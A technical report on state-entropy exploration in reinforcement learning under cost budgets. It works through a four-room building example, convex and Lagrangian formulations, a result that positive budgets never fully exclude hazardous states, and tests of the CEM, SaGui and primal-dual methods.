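# State-entropy exploration under safety constraints

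## Agents that seek coverage, and the costs put on them

State-entropy exploration is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trial and error. Most reinforcement-learning agents learn from a reward, a number that the environment returns after each action. A state-entropy agent has no reward or task. It learns to spread its visits as evenly as possible over the possible states of its environment, and the entropy of the visits measures how even the spread is. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) introduced this objective as one answer to what an agent can usefully learn without a reward. Researchers have since used such agents to collect data and to prepare policies for later tasks.

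An agent that covers its states evenly also visits states where it does damage or that it cannot leave. Some researchers therefore assign a cost to visiting such states and limit the agent's total cost.

### Runs, policies and the visit distribution

The usual model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for each current state and action. It is Markov because these probabilities do not depend on how the agent reached the current state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy from a starting state produces a run, a sequence of states and actions also called a trajectory or an episode. The horizon is the number of steps in a run.

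As an example, an agent moves around a building with four plain rooms. The state is the room the agent is in, and an action is a choice of where to go next. The agent can get from any room to any other in one step, and a run lasts 100 steps.

The visit distribution, written d_π for a policy π, is the share of time that the policy spends in each state. Another name for it, common in the more mathematical papers, is the occupancy measure. For a finite horizon of T steps it is the probability of being in state s at step t, averaged over the steps:

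d_π(s) = (1/T) · Σ P(s_t = s), with t running from 0 to T − 1

An agent that walks round the four rooms in a fixed order visits each room 25 times in a run, so every room has a share of 0.25. The order of the visits does not affect the shares.

The other common form has no fixed horizon. It gives every later step less weight than the one before, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

d_π(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · P(s_t = s), with t running from 0 to infinity

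The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. Hazan and colleagues used this discounted form. The two forms can disagree about the same behaviour. With γ = 0.9, the agent that walks round the building in order has shares of 0.291, 0.262, 0.236 and 0.212, because earlier visits count for more. The effect shrinks as γ approaches 1, but discounting always sets a timescale of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026) therefore argue against discounting for exploration in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*. They think an explorer should also reach states beyond that artificial horizon, so they use the long-run distribution of visits instead. Work on exploration under safety limits mostly uses either the discounted form or the finite horizon.

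### Entropy as a measure of coverage

Shannon entropy reduces a distribution to a single number:

H(d) = −Σ d(s) · ln d(s), with the sum running over all states

State entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. An agent that never leaves one room has a state entropy of 0. If it divides its time equally between two rooms, the entropy is ln 2 = 0.693. An agent that spends 70 of its 100 steps in one of four rooms and 10 in each of the others has an entropy of 0.7 × 0.357 + 3 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.940. Equal time in all four rooms gives the maximum, ln 4 = 1.386, and the maximum for n states is ln n. Raising e to the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally visited rooms, which is about two and a half for an entropy of 0.940.

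The objective of Hazan and colleagues is to find the policy whose visit distribution has the highest entropy:

maximise H(d_π) over all policies π

In the plain building the maximum entropy is 1.386, and many policies achieve it. An agent with this objective, or a similar one, is a coverage-seeking agent. Earlier methods usually encouraged exploration by adding a bonus for novel states to the reward. Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, point out that such bonuses influence learning but are not meant to affect its final result, whereas an entropy objective defines what the finished policy should achieve. Hazan and colleagues also allowed for similar goals, such as matching a given target distribution of visits as closely as possible.

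Several papers measure the spread over state-action pairs instead of states. They use the distribution of how often the agent takes each action in each state, whose entropy equals the state entropy plus the average randomness of the actions. The agent that walks round the building in a fixed order has the same entropy, 1.386, by both measures, because it never varies its action. An agent that picks its next room at random from the other three has practically the same state entropy, but its state-action entropy is higher by ln 3, at about 2.485. State-action entropy is the more natural target for learning what every action does, but Mutti and Restelli point out in *An Intrinsically-Motivated Approach for Learning Highly Exploring and Fast Mixing Policies* (2019) that if the designer forces too much randomness on the actions, the agent may reach fewer states and so have fewer chances to try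 actions in them. Both measures differ from policy entropy, which is the randomness of the action choice within each state and can be high even if the agent stays near its starting point. The method in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) adds policy entropy to the reward.

*Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) uses another variant, which computes the entropy separately for each step of the run and adds up the results. The agent that walks round the building in order then scores zero, because at each step it is certain to be in one particular room. Published figures for "visitation entropy" are therefore comparable only where the definitions agree. For robots, whose positions and joint angles are continuous, the entropy is an integral over a density instead of a sum over states, and it can be negative.

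### What coverage is good for

The most common use of coverage-seeking agents is pretraining. The agent learns to explore before anyone has chosen its task, and the resulting policy is then the starting point for learning that task. *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate* (Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli, 2021) shows that if the later task is to reach an unknown goal state, a policy that visits states uniformly minimises the worst-case regret, which is the shortfall against a policy made for that goal. The paper's algorithm, MEPOL, maximises the entropy of the finite-horizon visit distribution. In simulation, a four-legged robot learned to jump and rotate, and a humanoid learned to crawl and stand up, though neither was trained specifically for these skills. Starting an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm from these policies helped it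 considerably on later tasks.

*K-Myriad* (De Paola, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) trains up to 50 policies together so that their pooled state visits have high entropy, then picks the one that does best on the new task and continues training from it. In its tests, this beat starting from either a random policy or a single general-purpose exploring policy. *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (2026) presents a related method that adds reward for states near the boundary of the novelty distribution. The method reduced the data needed for later learning, but the paper leaves a rigorous theoretical account to future work.

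Coverage also helps an agent learn how its environment works, which is the idea behind reward-free exploration. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) defined this in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* as a two-phase procedure. In the exploration phase, the agent completes a number of fixed-length runs without seeing any reward and records every state, action and transition. In the planning phase, it can no longer interact with the environment. It receives a reward function, possibly chosen by an adversary, and must use the recorded data to compute a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. The method must succeed for any number of reward functions, and better methods need fewer runs in the exploration phase.

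Exploring without a reward is useful because designers often adjust a reward by trial and error until the agent behaves as they intended, and collecting new data for each attempt is expensive. For an environment with S states, A actions and horizon T, Jin and colleagues prove that any method that explores without knowing the reward needs on the order of S²AT²/ε² runs in the worst case. They also give an algorithm that comes close to this bound, apart from a higher power of T. If the agent knows the reward from the start, SAT²/ε² runs are enough, up to constants and logarithms. Not knowing the reward therefore multiplies the number of runs needed in the worst case by roughly S, which is 4 in the plain building.

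Reward-free exploration and entropy maximisation overlap but are not the same. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues visits each state with a probability proportional to the highest probability with which any policy could reach it, rather than aiming for an even spread. It ignores states that even the best-aimed policy would almost never reach, since these hardly affect any policy's total reward. Jin and colleagues show that a policy with exactly maximal state entropy gives similar coverage. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that finding a maximum-entropy policy takes fewer runs than reward-free exploration when the number of states is large and ε is small.

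### Why coverage invites harm

Yang and Spaan give the example of an agent that runs a power network, where unlimited experimentation could cause a blackout. The objective itself creates the difficulty, because entropy is the average of −ln d(s), which is largest for the states the agent visits least. If the agent has so far avoided hazards, hazardous states tend to be among these.

Suppose the building also has a hot room, where the agent incurs a cost of 1 per step and which it can leave at any time. The maximum entropy rises from ln 4 = 1.386 to ln 5 = 1.609, and to reach it the agent must spend 20 of its 100 steps in the hot room. Moving the first step there from the plain rooms raises the entropy by 0.042, while the twentieth adds only about 0.0003. A coverage-seeking agent that has never been in the hot room therefore has a strong incentive to go in, and without a cost limit the objective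 gives it no reason to stay out. When Yang and Spaan mapped where MEPOL's policies spent their time in three simple simulated environments, they found that the policies visited dangerous areas as well as safe ones.

Reward-free exploration has the same tendency for a different reason. Its guarantee covers every reward function, including one that rewards the agent for standing in the hot room. To plan for that reward, the agent must know how to get there, so it must have entered the room during exploration.

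Much of the theory sets this problem aside by assumption. Mutti and colleagues assume that the environment is ergodic under every policy, which means roughly that the agent can always get back to every state and that its visits settle into one long-run pattern. They say the assumption serves to exclude "unsafe behaviors or dangerous states". Adamczyk and colleagues make a similar assumption, and in their grid-world test the simulator returns the agent to the start whenever it enters an absorbing state, which it could not otherwise leave. Real environments have no such reset, so a robot that falls down a stairwell stays there until someone retrieves it.

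### Costs, budgets and the rest of the building

The standard way to add a limit is the constrained MDP. It is an ordinary MDP with two additions, a cost for each state and action and a budget for the total. In the version that Yang and Spaan use, a policy is safe if its expected total cost over the horizon stays within the budget B:

maximise H(d_π) subject to E[Σ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ B

The cost c is usually 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, and the expectation E is an average over many runs. An infinite budget reduces the problem to the ordinary MDP. Yang and Spaan prefer a finite horizon without discounting because many real budgets are physical quantities, such as the battery capacity of an electric vehicle, where a unit of charge used late in the journey drains the battery as much as one used early. A limit on the expected total cost is called an expected-cost constraint. Stricter constraints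 limit the probability of a bad run or forbid bad runs altogether.

The limit need not concern safety. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, also list resource budgets and imitation. An imitation requirement lets the agent explore as long as its visit distribution stays close to that of an expert or an earlier policy. It can be useful to train such an agent before its task is known. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, consider the case where engineers can train an agent in a laboratory but do not yet know what it will have to do outside. Their method trains a guide to explore safely without a reward, so that the agent can adapt quickly once the task is known.

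Two more additions to the building stand for harms of other sorts. Like the hot room, each joins the four plain rooms on its own. The first is a pit, which the agent can enter but never leave. It is an absorbing state, and entering it is an irreversible step, one after which the agent can no longer reach some states that it could reach before. The other is a locked wing of 12 rooms. Once the agent has unlocked the wing it stays open, and the number of rooms within reach goes from 4 to 16. The maximum entropy over the rooms goes from 1.386 to ln 16 = 2.773, exactly twice as much. (Strictly, the state must now also record whether the lock is open; the entropy here counts rooms only.)

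The pit and the wing have no cost until a designer assigns one. The hot room already has a cost, and a budget of 10 lets the agent spend an average of ten steps per run there. A budget appears to limit only what someone has assigned a cost to, and only down to the allowed amount. Does such a limit keep an agent that tries to go everywhere out of hazards and out of states it cannot leave? Does it stop the agent from opening up more and more of its environment?

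## Maximum entropy under a cost budget as a convex problem

Searching over policies for the highest state entropy within a budget is awkward because entropy is not a concave function of the policy. Searching over visit distributions instead makes the problem convex. The distributions that meet the budget form a convex set and entropy is concave over them, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. For an environment as small as the building, solving the convex problem gives exact answers, including how long the agent spends in the hot room at each budget.

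### Which visit distributions an agent can achieve

An agent cannot have any visit distribution it likes, because it can enter a state only from states that lead there. Let d(s, a) be the share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. Let d₀(s) be the probability that a run starts in s, and P(s | s', a') the probability of moving to s after taking action a' in s'. In the discounted form, a set of non-negative shares is achievable exactly when it satisfies one equation for every state s:

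Σ_a d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · d₀(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s', a') · d(s', a'), with the last sum running over all s' and a'

In these flow equations, the left side is the time spent in s, and the right side adds up the ways of getting there, by starting in s or by moving into it. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) also gives the version for long-run visits, which drops the starting term and γ and requires the visit shares to add up to one. With a finite horizon, similar equations link each step to the next, and the visit distribution is the average of the distributions at each step.

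The equations are linear, so their non-negative solutions form a polytope, a flat-sided solid like a cube but usually in many more dimensions. If two visit distributions are achievable, so is any average of them, since the agent can toss a coin at the start of each run and follow one of two policies throughout. Going back from shares to a policy takes one division:

π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σ d(s, a'), with the sum running over all actions a'

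We only need to consider stationary policies here, which look only at the current state. Hazan and colleagues rely on a known result that every policy using the whole history of a run has the same visit distribution as some stationary policy.

Entropy is concave on this polytope: the entropy of an average of two distributions is at least the average of their entropies. The expected cost is linear, because it is the sum of c(s, a) · d(s, a). A budget of B over T steps allows an average cost per step of b = B/T, and this limit slices the polytope with a flat cut that leaves a smaller polytope. The constrained problem is therefore

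maximise H(d) subject to the flow equations, d ≥ 0 and Σ c(s, a) · d(s, a) ≤ b

Hazan and colleagues use a six-state example to show that entropy is not concave in the policy. In a similar case, an agent chooses left or right twice. It ends on the left after two lefts, on the right after two rights, and in the middle otherwise. One policy goes left first with probability 2/3 and then left again with probability 1/2, but always goes right after a first right. This policy and its mirror image each reach every end state with probability 1/3, so the entropy over the end states is ln 3 = 1.099. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that starts left or right with equal probability and repeats its first choice with probability 3/4. It reaches the three end states with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, which lowers the entropy to 1.082. Averaging the action probabilities does not average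 the visits, because the probability of each path is a product of two action probabilities. Tossing a coin at the start to pick one of the two policies does average the visits, and the division above converts the result into a single policy that repeats its first choice with probability 2/3.

A standard solver can solve the convex form if the designer knows the transition probabilities and the environment is small. The problem has one variable for each state-action pair, so it soon becomes too large. For this reason, Yang and Spaan's CEM and the penalty method of Wolf and colleagues search over policy parameters instead.

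### Why the Bellman equation does not apply directly

Most reinforcement learning rests on the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a state is the reward the agent expects there plus the (discounted) value of the next state. The equation depends on rewards adding up over the steps of a run. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, point out that general concave functions of the visits, including entropy, lack this additive structure. The value function is then not well defined, so methods that learn one, such as Q-learning, lose their basis.

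The first step in the hot room adds far more entropy than the twentieth, so no fixed reward can represent the value of a step there, which depends on the agent's behaviour throughout that run and its other runs. Policy entropy can be added up step by step because it measures the randomness of each action choice, but it does not ensure coverage. Yang and colleagues therefore also reward their guide for the distance it moves at each step.

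What remains usable is the gradient. If the share of state s rises slightly, the entropy changes at the rate

r(s) = −ln d(s) − 1

and an algorithm can treat this as a reward. Wolf and colleagues call it a pseudo-reward. By the chain rule, the small change of policy that increases entropy fastest is the one that increases the total of r fastest while r stays fixed. Once the policy has changed, so have the visits, and the algorithm must recompute r. An agent that spends 70 of its 100 steps in one of the four plain rooms and 10 in each of the others has a reward of −0.643 in its favourite room and 1.303 elsewhere. As it moves towards the neglected rooms the rewards converge, and at equal shares they are all 0.386.

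At that point the reward no longer guides the agent, because staying in one room forever collects 0.386 per step, as much as visiting all four evenly. Zahavy and colleagues prove more generally that in some environments no fixed reward can replace the entropy objective, because any fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy and no deterministic policy maximises entropy in those environments. They treat the problem as a repeated game in which one player sets the rewards and the other chooses a policy in response. The average of the policies over all rounds is a solution, though the policy from a single round need not be one.

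### A price on cost

The Lagrangian turns the budget into a price. It subtracts from the entropy a charge for every unit of cost above the budget, and credits every unit below it:

L(d, μ) = H(d) − μ · (Σ c(s, a) · d(s, a) − b)

The multiplier μ ≥ 0 is the penalty per unit of cost. With μ fixed, the agent maximises L without the budget constraint. This amounts to maximising the reward −ln d(s) − 1 − μ · c(s, a), which changes as d changes. If μ is too small, the agent exceeds the budget, and if μ is too large, it leaves part of the budget unused.

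Let D(μ) be the maximum value of L at multiplier μ ≥ 0. D(μ) is at least the highest entropy achievable within the budget, because the multiplier term in L is zero or positive for any distribution that meets the budget. Strong duality means that the two are equal at some μ, so maximizing L at that μ gives the highest entropy within the budget. Minimizing D(μ) finds this μ.

Slater's condition guarantees this. It requires some policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget, in other words a baseline policy with room to spare. Ying, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove that under this condition strong duality holds for any concave objective and convex constraint on the visits, even though the problem is not convex in the policy. They assume that the family of policies can come arbitrarily close to every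 achievable visit distribution. They also bound the multiplier:

0 ≤ μ* ≤ (H* − H_base) / ξ

Here H* is the best entropy within the budget, H_base is the entropy of the baseline policy, and ξ is its unspent budget per step. The bound holds because H_base + μ* · ξ cannot exceed H*. An algorithm can therefore limit its search for the multiplier μ* to a known interval, which grows as ξ shrinks.

### The hot room at different budgets

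The building is simple enough to solve by hand if the agent's visits are freely choosable, which they are apart from the first step of a run. At the optimum, no shift of time between two visited rooms can help, so −ln d(s) − 1 − μ · c(s) must be the same in each. This fixes the form of the answer:

d(s) = exp(−μ · c(s)) / Σ exp(−μ · c(s')), with the sum running over all states s'

Each state gets a share proportional to exp(−μ × its cost). The hot room has a cost of 1 per step and the plain rooms have none, so setting the hot room's share equal to the per-step budget gives the table.

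| Budget per 100-step run | Share of the hot room | Share of each plain room | Entropy | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.386 | none |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2475 | 1.428 | 3.21 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.2375 | 1.515 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.225 | 1.573 | 0.81 |
| 20 or more | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.609 | 0 |

At a budget of 5 steps, or 5% of the run, the multiplier is ln(0.2375/0.05) = ln 4.75 = 1.56. This is also the rate at which entropy would rise if the designer relaxed the budget. Minimizing the dual function D(μ) = ln(4 + exp(−μ)) + 0.05μ gives the same entropy. The function equals 1.609 at μ = 0, 1.524 at μ = 1 and 1.520 at μ = 2, and its minimum is 1.515 at μ = 1.56. A baseline policy that divides its time evenly among the plain rooms has an entropy of 1.386 and leaves the whole 5% unused, so the bound of Ying and colleagues gives μ* ≤ 2.58, which is looser but consistent with the exact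 value.

At the optimum, the penalised reward is 0.438 in all five rooms. If the reward were frozen at this value, an agent maximising it could exceed the 5% budget, even staying in the hot room forever, without losing any reward. The budget holds only while the reward keeps changing with the agent's visits.

In most environments walls, distances and chance restrict the visits, and the flow equations then need multipliers of their own. Let v(s) be the multiplier on the equation for state s. The optimal shares d* satisfy

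v(s) = max over a of [ −ln d*(s) − 1 − μ · c(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s' | s, a) · v(s') ]

This is a Bellman equation for the frozen reward, so the optimal policy also maximizes the reward that its own visits create. A high-cost corridor can receive a sizeable share of the visits if it leads to states that the agent seldom reaches. *Duality between density function and value function* (2019) develops the duality between visits and values for optimal control and uses it to add safety constraints.

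### Why a positive budget does not keep the agent out

In the table, the hot room has a positive share at every budget except zero. The same holds in any finite environment, given a condition on the budget. This report derives that result from the convex form rather than quoting a theorem from one of these papers.

Suppose that some policy meets the budget with room to spare, and that the best distribution within the budget, d*, gives no time to some state s that the agent could reach. Take a policy that does reach s and spends a share p of its time there, at an average cost of C per step. Mix a little of it into d*, with a small weight δ, and add the baseline policy with weight kδ to pay for it:

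(1 − δ − kδ) · d* + δ · d_reach + kδ · d_base

The baseline policy leaves ξ of the budget unspent per step, so k = (C − b)/ξ is enough to keep the mixture within the budget (if C is below b, k can be zero). The mixture is achievable because the polytope is convex.

State s now has a share of at least δp, which adds about δp · ln(1/(δp)) to the entropy. The entropy from other states may fall, but by at most a fixed multiple of δ, because the slope of the entropy is finite wherever d* is positive. For small enough δ, the logarithm makes the gain larger than the loss, so the mixture has more entropy than d* and d* was not the best distribution. In the building, moving a thousandth of the agent's time into the unvisited hot room raises the entropy by 0.0065.

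The optimum must therefore visit every reachable state with positive probability, however costly the state is. If the objective is state-action entropy, the same holds for every action in every reachable state. When some policy stays strictly under a positive budget, the constraint limits time in hazardous states but does not eliminate it. Only a zero budget is sure to exclude those states. With a zero budget and no negative costs, no policy can stay strictly under budget, and any time in a costly state violates the constraint.

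A higher cost reduces the optimal share of time in a hazard, but never to zero. If the hot room costs 100 per step and the budget stays at 5, the optimal share is 0.0005, or one step in every twenty runs. If the hot room instead keeps its original cost and the designer adds a second hazard that costs 2 per step, the optimal agent under the 5% budget spends 3.8% of its time in the hot room and 0.6% in the costlier room. To exclude one hazard and limit time in another, the designer needs two constraints, one with a zero budget. A zero budget also makes unreachable any harmless rooms that the agent can reach only through the forbidden one.

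The derivation applies to state visits pooled over many runs, where an agent can enter a hazard in one run out of a thousand. It does not hold when the agent's objective is the entropy of a single run.

It also depends on the infinite slope of −x · ln x at zero. Because algorithms need bounded gradients, Hazan and colleagues replace the entropy with a smoothed version,

H_σ(d) = −Σ d(s) · ln(d(s) + σ)

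which differs from the true entropy by at most σ times the number of states. Its slope for an unvisited state is ln(1/σ), or 6.9 for σ = 0.001, and a high enough price can outweigh that. With this σ and a budget of 5 steps for the hot room and any further hazards, a sixth room that costs more than about 4.2 per step gets no time at all. With σ = 0.000001 the threshold is about 8.6. Under the exact entropy, a room costing 5 per step would still get about one step in every hundred runs. Smoothing can therefore exclude the worst hazards, but the threshold follows from a numerical setting that designers choose for accuracy, and it rises as they ask for more.

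Smoothing also matters for duality. Wolf and colleagues note that when costs are linear, strong duality does not need Slater's condition and only requires one policy within the budget. The hot room with a zero budget is an exception for the exact entropy. There, D(μ) = ln(4 + exp(−μ)), which approaches 1.386 as μ grows but never reaches it, so no finite multiplier μ keeps the agent out of the room. With the smoothed entropy and σ = 0.001, a multiplier of about 6.5 is enough to keep it out.

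Even then, a trained policy may not stay out of the hot room completely. Ying et al. and Wolf et al. both use softmax policies, which give every action a positive probability. If one action leads to the hot room, such a policy can bring its expected cost arbitrarily close to zero but cannot meet a zero budget exactly, so full exclusion requires removing that action.

### Other limits on the visits

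Cost budgets are only one kind of convex constraint. Ying and colleagues also let a designer require the visit distribution to stay within a set distance of a convex region, which may be a single point that represents a known safe policy. Wolf and colleagues measure closeness to a reference policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(d, d_ref) = Σ d(s, a) · ln(d(s, a) / d_ref(s, a))

Whether the agent can enter a hazard that the reference policy avoids depends on how the designer measures closeness to that policy. Suppose the reference policy divides its time evenly among the four plain rooms. The optimal distribution for the 5% budget is at a Euclidean distance of 0.056 from it, so any limit above that allows a 5% share in the hot room. The KL divergence is infinite if the agent spends any time where the reference policy spends none, so any finite KL limit excludes the hot room.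 If the reference policy is instead a softmax policy that spends 0.1% of its time in the hot room, a KL limit of 0.148 nats is enough for a 5% share.

A designer can also cap the time spent in particular states. *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) limits the state density, the continuous-space counterpart of the visit distribution, on the grounds that densities have a clear physical meaning. A 5% cap on the hot room is the same constraint as a budget of 5 steps. With several hazards the two differ, because separate caps limit the time in each hazard, while a shared budget can go mostly to one. The paper's method does not guarantee that the limits hold during training, and it sometimes violates them in the first iterations.

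Before this work on visits, *Entropy Maximization for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Savas, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) studied the entropy of paths under constraints on expected reward. Path entropy measures how unpredictable the whole sequence of states is, which matters for a robot that an adversary may be watching. An agent that walks round the four rooms in a fixed order has maximal state entropy but zero path entropy. The extended version, *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018), writes the problem as a convex program with flow equations much like those above. It replaces the reward constraint with a rule such as "never enter region A", which the agent must satisfy with at least a given probability.

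Unlike state entropy, path entropy may have no maximum. Suppose an agent in a room leaves for good with probability q at each step and otherwise stays. Its path entropy is 2 bits at q = 0.5, 4.7 bits at 0.1 and 8.1 bits at 0.01, and it keeps growing as q shrinks. But at q = 0 the agent never leaves, and the entropy is zero. Savas and colleagues give conditions under which the maximum is finite, and correct their earlier paper, which relied on a proposition that does not hold in general.

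Where the maximum path entropy is finite, the mixing argument also applies to paths. Giving a small probability δ to a path the agent never takes adds about δ · ln(1/δ) to the path entropy and loses only an amount proportional to δ. So if the agent must stay out of region A with probability at least 0.95, and can stay out completely, the policy with maximum path entropy still enters A in some runs.

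## Algorithms that maximise entropy under a constraint, and how they did in tests

The hot room can be solved exactly because it has few states and known transition probabilities. A simulated robot's state may consist of 36 numbers, and the algorithm that trains it does not know how the environment will respond to an action. The algorithm can only run the current policy, record the states and costs, and use these records to estimate how evenly the agent spreads its visits and how much cost it incurs. It then sets the penalty on cost and adjusts the policy's parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. Three published methods do this in different ways and have different proven guarantees for the trained policy.

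### CEM and its nearest-neighbour estimate

Yang and Spaan published CEM (constrained entropy maximization) in 2023. It is designed for continuous states, where counting visits does not work because an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. CEM instead measures the distance from each recorded state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other recorded states. A long distance means that the agent rarely visits that region. With N recorded states, the density around one of them is roughly k/(N · V), where V is the volume of the ball centred on that state that reaches its k-th neighbour. The entropy estimate is the average of ln(N · V/k) over the recorded states, up to a small correction. If an agent on a flat surface doubles all the distances between its recorded states, every V grows fourfold and the estimate rises by ln 4 ≈ 1.386.

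A round of training has four steps:

1. The agent follows the current policy for a batch of runs and records the states and costs.
2. CEM compares the average total cost per run with the budget B and updates the multiplier: μ ← max(0, μ + η · (average cost − B)), where η is a step size.
3. CEM adjusts the policy to raise the entropy estimate minus μ times the cost. It takes several small steps on the same batch, and stops when the new visit distribution is more than a set KL divergence away from the old one.
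4. CEM discards the batch and starts again with the new policy.

The limit in step 3 is a trust region. The batch comes from the old policy, so CEM has to reweight the recorded states to estimate the new policy's entropy, and the estimate becomes unreliable as the two policies differ more.

Steps 2 and 3 measure cost differently. The multiplier is updated using the undiscounted total, which is what the budget limits. The policy update uses discounted cost, because gradients based on the total cost of long runs vary too much from batch to batch. Yang and Spaan prove that if the discounted excess is a strictly increasing function of the undiscounted one, this substitution rescales the multiplier but leaves the optimal policy unchanged. That condition holds approximately when runs are much longer than 1/(1 − γ) steps, so with γ = 0.99 a run of 1,000 steps is long enough but one of 100 is not.

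They also argue that CEM converges to within some distance of the best multiplier, and that this distance depends on how far each policy update falls short of the optimum. This requires the objective to be strongly concave, curving by at least a fixed amount in every direction. They concede that the objective may not be strongly concave, and suggest adding a term to make it so. Wolf and colleagues class CEM as heuristic because it has no global guarantee, even in small finite environments.

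### CEM against three other agents

Yang and Spaan tested CEM in five simulated environments, with ten random seeds in each and a cost of 1 for every unsafe interaction. In the simplest, BasicNav, the agent moves on a plane with a hazard in the centre. In MountainCar, a cart must not go too far left, and in CartPole, a cart must stay within a region. The other two environments come from Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks. In PointGoal, which has 36-dimensional states, a simple robot moves among hazards and a vase. In CarButton, which has 56-dimensional states, a car must avoid fixed hazards, moving obstacles and the wrong button. The agents received no reward from the environment.

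MEPOL, which ignores cost, explored very well everywhere but exceeded the budget. Two other agents used SAC-λ, an algorithm that maximises policy entropy and puts a multiplier on cost. One of them also received a bonus for states far from their nearest neighbours. Both finished within the budget and raised their state entropy considerably in MountainCar and CartPole, but they explored poorly in BasicNav, PointGoal and CarButton. Only CEM explored widely while keeping its cost within the budget.

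The SAC-λ agents' objective is a likelier cause of their caution than the cost limit alone, since CEM had the same limit. An agent that acts at random near a hazard will sometimes enter it, so the easiest way to keep its actions random and its cost low is to stay well away. An agent that maximises state entropy can move precisely along the edge of a hazard.

Yang and Spaan plot the average cost per run over the whole of training, but they claim only that CEM's final policy satisfies the constraint. The update rule could not guarantee this throughout training, because the multiplier rises only after a batch has exceeded the cost budget. Unless the multiplier starts high, the agent has to exceed the budget before the penalty takes effect. This is acceptable in a simulator, but a real robot would have caused damage by then.

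### A safe explorer as a guide for later tasks

One way around this problem is to let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator, then use the trained policy to supervise learning in the real world. Yang and colleagues' method, SaGui (for "safe guide"), trains a guide policy without rewards in the simulator. The guide then helps a second policy, the student, learn the real task.

The guide helps the student in two ways. First, the student gets an extra reward of μ · ln π_guide(a | s), which is higher for actions the guide would be likely to take. Because μ is the student's own safety multiplier, the weight on imitation grows while the student is unsafe and fades once it is safe. Second, the guide can act in the student's place. In the better of the two versions of this, the student acts from the start of each run until the first unsafe step, and the guide acts for the rest.

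Yang and colleagues tested SaGui on three Safety Gym navigation tasks with ten seeds each. Its guide policy maximised policy entropy plus a reward for distance moved, not state entropy. SaGui stayed within the safety budget throughout training on the target task. The only other method that did so used an expert policy already trained on that task, and its final policy was unsafe without the expert. Agents that learned from scratch exceeded the budget early in training, and on the hardest task they never became safe. Starting from a pretrained safe policy, without a separate guide, did not improve safety.

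These results leave out the violations during the guide's own training. The method also assumes that the simulator reproduces the costs of the real task, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the guide may be of no use if the costs differ. The guide also doesn't prevent the first unsafe step, because it takes over only afterwards. That is good enough when the budget allows several steps in the hot room, but it is too late in the pit, because the guide cannot get out either.

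Yang and Spaan used SaGui to find out whether the quality of exploration matters for the student. They compared three guides with learning from scratch, in PointGoal and CarButton:

| Guide | Reward on the new task | Safety while learning |
|---|---|---|
| MEPOL (wide coverage, no cost limit) | High, reached quickly | No clear improvement on learning from scratch |
| SAC-λ without bonus (safe, little coverage) | Worse than learning from scratch | Safe throughout |
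| CEM (wide coverage within the budget) | High, reached quickly | Safe throughout |

The MEPOL guide was itself unsafe and could not act as a rescuer, so the takeover was switched off for it. The SAC-λ guide's poor result matters when designing such limits, since a guide that is safe because it hardly moves can slow the student down more than no guide.

### Guarantees for the average policy

CEM is a primal-dual method: it alternates between improving the policy (the primal variable) and adjusting the multiplier (the dual variable). Ying and colleagues analyse a simpler primal-dual method. Each update takes one gradient step on the policy to raise the Lagrangian, and moves the multiplier up or down in proportion to the excess cost. The multiplier must stay between zero and a ceiling slightly above the bound that the baseline policy provides.

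Ying and colleagues prove that over N updates the average shortfall in the objective and the average excess cost both shrink at least as fast as N^(−1/3), up to constants. The rate improves to N^(−1/2) if the objective is strongly concave, as state-action entropy is in a finite environment. State entropy is not strongly concave, because two policies can visit each state with the same frequency but choose different actions. At these rates, reducing the error tenfold takes about 100 times as many updates for state-action entropy and 1,000 times as many for state entropy. Ying and colleagues assume exact gradients and leave open how much data the method needs when it has to estimate them.

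A guarantee for the average does not cover the last policy, which is the one an operator would normally deploy. Suppose that the budget in the hot room example is 5 steps per run and that the agent finds the best policy for each new multiplier before the multiplier changes again. If the multiplier moves by 0.2 for every step above or below the budget, it settles at the correct value of 1.56 within about five updates. If it moves by 0.5, it ends up alternating between about 1.02 and 2.66, and the agent alternates between a policy that spends 8.3 steps in the hot room and one that spends 1.7. The average is 5 steps, but every second policy exceeds the budget by about two-thirds.

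Averaging the network weights of the two policies does not solve this, because a network's behaviour is not a linear function of its weights, so the averaged network may behave like neither original. Choosing between the policies by coin toss before each run would keep the expected cost within budget, but half of the runs would follow the policy that exceeds it. With thousands of updates, the operator would also have to store thousands of networks. Wolf and colleagues make both objections to bounds on the average, which let violations cancel out and in practice do not yield a single policy to deploy.

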